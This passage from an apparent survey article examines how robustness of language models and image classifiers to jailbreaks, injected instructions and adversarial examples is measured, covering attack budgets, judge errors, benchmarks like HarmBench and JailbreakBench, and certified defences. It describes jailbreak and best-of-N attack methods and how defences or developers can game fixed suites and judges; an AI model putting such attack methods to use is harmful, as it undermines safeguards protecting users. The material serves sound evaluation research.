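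Different sets of stored attacks can rank models consistently. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) ranked models by their resistance to a selection of stored attacks and found that a different selection barely changed the order. Excluding from each model's score the attacks originally made against that model didn't change the order at all. So attacks made against a model don't necessarily put it at a disadvantage in the ranking, at least when the full set comes from many different targets. But this consistency doesn't show that searching for new attacks against each model would give the same order.

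Models can rank differently on the same text depending on where it appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models with identical injected instructions, placed either in a tool's output or in its description. Depending on the task type, 38.5% to 57.7% of the 78 model pairs changed order between the two placements. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs.

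## Whether adaptive results can be compared and repeated

Supporters of fixed sets reasonably object that two laboratories rarely run the same adaptive test. An adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill, the model that writes the attacks, the number of tries and the judge that decides what counts as a success. Two laboratories can therefore report very different numbers for one system without either making a mistake. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 had this problem because the attacking model changed between tests.

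*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a result can depend on the attacker's skill. The image defence it attacks makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions for them. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 small photographs, with the same limit on pixel changes throughout. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row above.

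| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, the standard suite | 61.8% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Search on a simplified copy of the defence | 32.6% |
| Averaging over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps and a better objective | 11.3% |

An evaluator who stopped at the second row would have reported more than five times the accuracy in the last row. But a second team, working at about the same time, reduced accuracy to 13.8% with a different attack. The teams published together and may have shared ideas, so this isn't a clean replication, but it does suggest that skilled attackers can reach similar results.

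### A success rate needs a budget

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success each time someone tries it on a particular input, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-0.02)^N$$

If each try at an attack has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one try, 18% for 10 and about 87% for 100. Two laboratories could report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same attack on the same system, so a success rate means very little without the number of tries.

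Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two jailbreaks unequal numbers of tries. The reported success rates against Llama 2 13B were 89% of requests for the new jailbreak and 31% for the older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one got a single answer from the model after its search. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per try would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

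Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. Another study had sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B and reported a 31% success rate with no attack and one answer per request. The best of its 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, with about 50 tries. Chouldechova's team sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers more, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that their judge called harmful. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

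### When tries aren't independent

The 87% figure assumes that every input has the same 2% chance. An average of 2% can hide very different situations:

| Chance per try | Average after 1 try | Average after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every input | 2% | 87% |
| 10% on a fifth of inputs, 0% on the rest | 2% | 20% |
| 100% on one input in 50, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% |

If the tries on each input are independent, an average chance of 2% gives at most 87%, because unequal chances between inputs can only lower the result.

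The tries may also affect each other. An attacker who keeps sending nearly the same text gains less from each repeat, and a company may block an account after a few suspicious messages. A search that learns from its failures can do better than the formula predicts. Jain and colleagues showed this by comparing attackers with and without a memory.

Papers can make attacks easier to compare by plotting success rate against the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such curves for three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse on the first try than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 tries it had overtaken the trained model, and after 1,000 it had succeeded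 on 93% of requests, compared with 75%. A paper that reported only the first try would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for anyone facing a persistent attacker.

Running 1,000 tries per request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues also estimate the rest of the curve from its beginning. They assume that the chances of success on different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests broken after $n$ tries, the share after a larger number $N$ is approximately

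$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$, estimated from the first $n$ tries, is smaller when more requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on any one try. For example, if an attack breaks 60% of requests in 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, it should break about 84% in 1,000 tries.

When this method used 100 tries to predict the result after 1,000, its predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Predictions made by applying the simple formula to each request's observed success rate were off by 12.0 points. The simple formula treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 tries and a 99% chance of breaking within 1,000.

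The equation always approaches 100% as $N$ grows, so it can't describe a request that never works. That makes it risky to extend the curve far beyond the range Feng and colleagues checked.

### Different judges, different rates

Changing only the judge can change the result. After 1,000 tries, Feng and colleagues' random-letter attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B according to one judge and 88% according to another.

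Using the same judge for every model doesn't completely solve this. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $h$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $m$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

$$ha+m(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because $h$ is 76% and $m$ is 16% for the first system, while $h$ is 90% and $m$ is 30% for the second. They recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

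Estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 answers. Agreement ranged from 56% for a program that looks for particular phrases to 91% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the unusual outputs that attacks produce. Both results could be right if judges are much less accurate on unusual answers than on familiar ones.

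Sentiment and entailment tests avoid this problem because a program can compare the model's label with the recorded one.

### Running the same attacks afresh on every model

Evaluators can standardise the attacks without storing the examples. AutoAttack does this for image classifiers by running the same four attacks on each model. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. The evaluator doesn't have to tune anything, so the results depend much less on each laboratory's skill.

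*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports results for more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For nearly all of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had claimed, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The paper recommends AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but doesn't present it as a definitive test.

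RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, adds rules about which models can enter. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have no usable gradient, behave randomly or run an optimisation each time they classify an image, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them. AutoAttack also gives a warning if the search that uses only the model's outputs lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient searches, since an attacker who can see the gradient should normally do better. One defence that triggered the warning had a claimed accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Restarting the output-only search 30 times lowered this to 7.4%.

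In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to jailbreaks. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, using 510 forbidden behaviours. They fixed the judge and the maximum answer length, because they had found that changing the length alone could shift success rates by up to 30%. No attack worked well on every model, and no model withstood every attack, so testing with only one method could have made almost any model look robust.

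### Storing the successful attacks

In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues fixed the 100 harmful requests, the judge and the scoring, but let attackers design their own methods, since a good attack on one defence may be useless on another. For each attack, the project stores the prompts, the model's answers, the judge's decisions and the number of queries. Anyone can then rerun the prompts or pass the saved answers to a better judge. For one version of Llama 2 protected by a filter, the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 12.8 million across the listed attacks.

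Stored records make it easier to catch mistakes by the attacker. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' study had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the limit, which made the image defence look weaker than it was. One of the defence's designers found the error. For the corrected version, the researchers saved every altered image and wrote a separate program to check it against the original defence. This kind of check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to repeat the search.

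Rerunning stored prompts does not repeat the search that found them, so it can confirm that an attack worked but not that another laboratory would have found it. If the company has since updated the model, the prompts may also stop working even if the model is no more robust. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, a limitation that fixed test sets share.

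### How a standard suite becomes a fixed target

A suite that runs a new search for attacks on each model still uses the same search methods each time. Developers can train against those methods or choose the version of a defence that scores best against them, and the score may then rise more than robustness does.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model, R2D2, against GCG, a gradient-guided search for suffixes that was the strongest attack on robust models in their tests. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. R2D2 improved less against attacks that work differently from GCG. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* later reported a 100% success rate against R2D2 with an attack adapted to it. HarmBench keeps 410 of its behaviours for testing and forbids developers to tune on them, but developers can still train against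 the attack methods.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show a defence doing much better on a standard suite than under a tailored attack. This is more likely because its designers used the suite on a kind of model it doesn't handle well than because they tuned the defence to AutoAttack. There is no sign of such tuning, and the defence's randomness would have kept it out of RobustBench.

RobustBench tests defences with a standard attack suite, AutoAttack, which can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. It partly deals with this problem by also listing lower scores obtained with outside attacks. Finding those lower scores still takes the skilled, unstandardised work that AutoAttack was supposed to replace, but the defences have all been tested against at least the same set of attacks.

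### Why language models make this harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), argue that research on attacking and defending language models has all the old problems of image classification and several new ones. Their argument has three parts:

- **Definition.** An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and a jailbreak can use any text at all.
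- **Solution.** Without a precise goal, a program has nothing exact to optimise. Text also changes in jumps, so gradients are less useful, and people still find attacks that programs miss.
- **Evaluation.** Judges make mistakes, and companies update their models without announcing it. Testing whether a defence leaves the model useful is also difficult, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe.

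They point out that a defence could use the evaluator's judge as its own filter and block anything the judge would classify as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, whatever its real failure rate.

The version for a 2026 conference has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In it, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved. They also acknowledge that researchers may be struggling because they have moved from toy problems to real ones.

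Rando and colleagues' argument is convincing for jailbreaks but weaker for the tests in AdvGLUE, because a film review has a recorded label and an evaluator can limit the attacker to replacing 15% of the words. They recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding. Adaptive word-substitution tests are a reasonable candidate for such study, provided people check the altered sentences.

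### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed adaptive attack shows only that this search found nothing, and a different kind of attack might work the first time. Even repeating the same attack on the same input might succeed, since 100 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of about 3% per try. At that rate, another 100 tries would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

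Evaluators can at least check that the search can find adversarial examples when they exist. Zhang and colleagues used a test that retrains the last layer of the defended model so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The defence's original evaluation found the example in this altered model only 60% of the time, so it would have missed many real failures too.

A certificate covers every allowed alteration, so it gives assurance that a failed search can't. In the earlier example, a direct attack left a model right on 35 of 100 sentences. If a certificate also covers 20 of those 35, robust accuracy must lie between 20% and 35%. The other 15 sentences are unresolved, and a better attack might lower the upper figure or a better proof might raise the lower one.

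Two ways to get a certificate are interval bounds, which Jia and colleagues used for film reviews, and randomised smoothing. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) describes smoothing as making many copies of a sentence with randomly masked or replaced words, classifying each copy and taking a vote. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), the condition for a certificate is that the correct label keeps at least half of the probability however the attacker alters the text within the limit.

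Simple masking shows why this works. Suppose each copy of a 20-word sentence keeps four random words and hides the rest. If an attacker changes one word, only 20% of the possible copies include it and the others stay the same, so the attack can change at most 20% of the votes. If the correct label had more than 70%, it must still win. Two changed words can affect 37% of the copies, so the correct label would need more than 87%. Three can affect 51%, so no certificate is possible even if the original vote was unanimous.

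The proof applies to the voting system, not to the model alone, and the system may need to run the model hundreds of times for each sentence. The system also estimates the vote from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Keeping fewer words would protect against more changes, but the model would make more ordinary mistakes because it would have less text to read.

A more basic limitation of certificates for language is that they cover only the changes specified in the proof. A proof about replacing words with listed synonyms doesn't cover paraphrases, typos or an added sentence. The recorded answer also has to be right for every version of the input that the proof covers, or the certificate may guarantee a wrong answer.

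Recent examples are small. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests seven small architectures on IMDB reviews with synonym substitutions. It measures certified accuracy on 1,000 reviews and accuracy under attack on 100. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It replaces one mechanism inside the model with a short program and proves several properties of that mechanism, including robustness, for 1,280 prompts, but the proof doesn't cover the original GPT-2.
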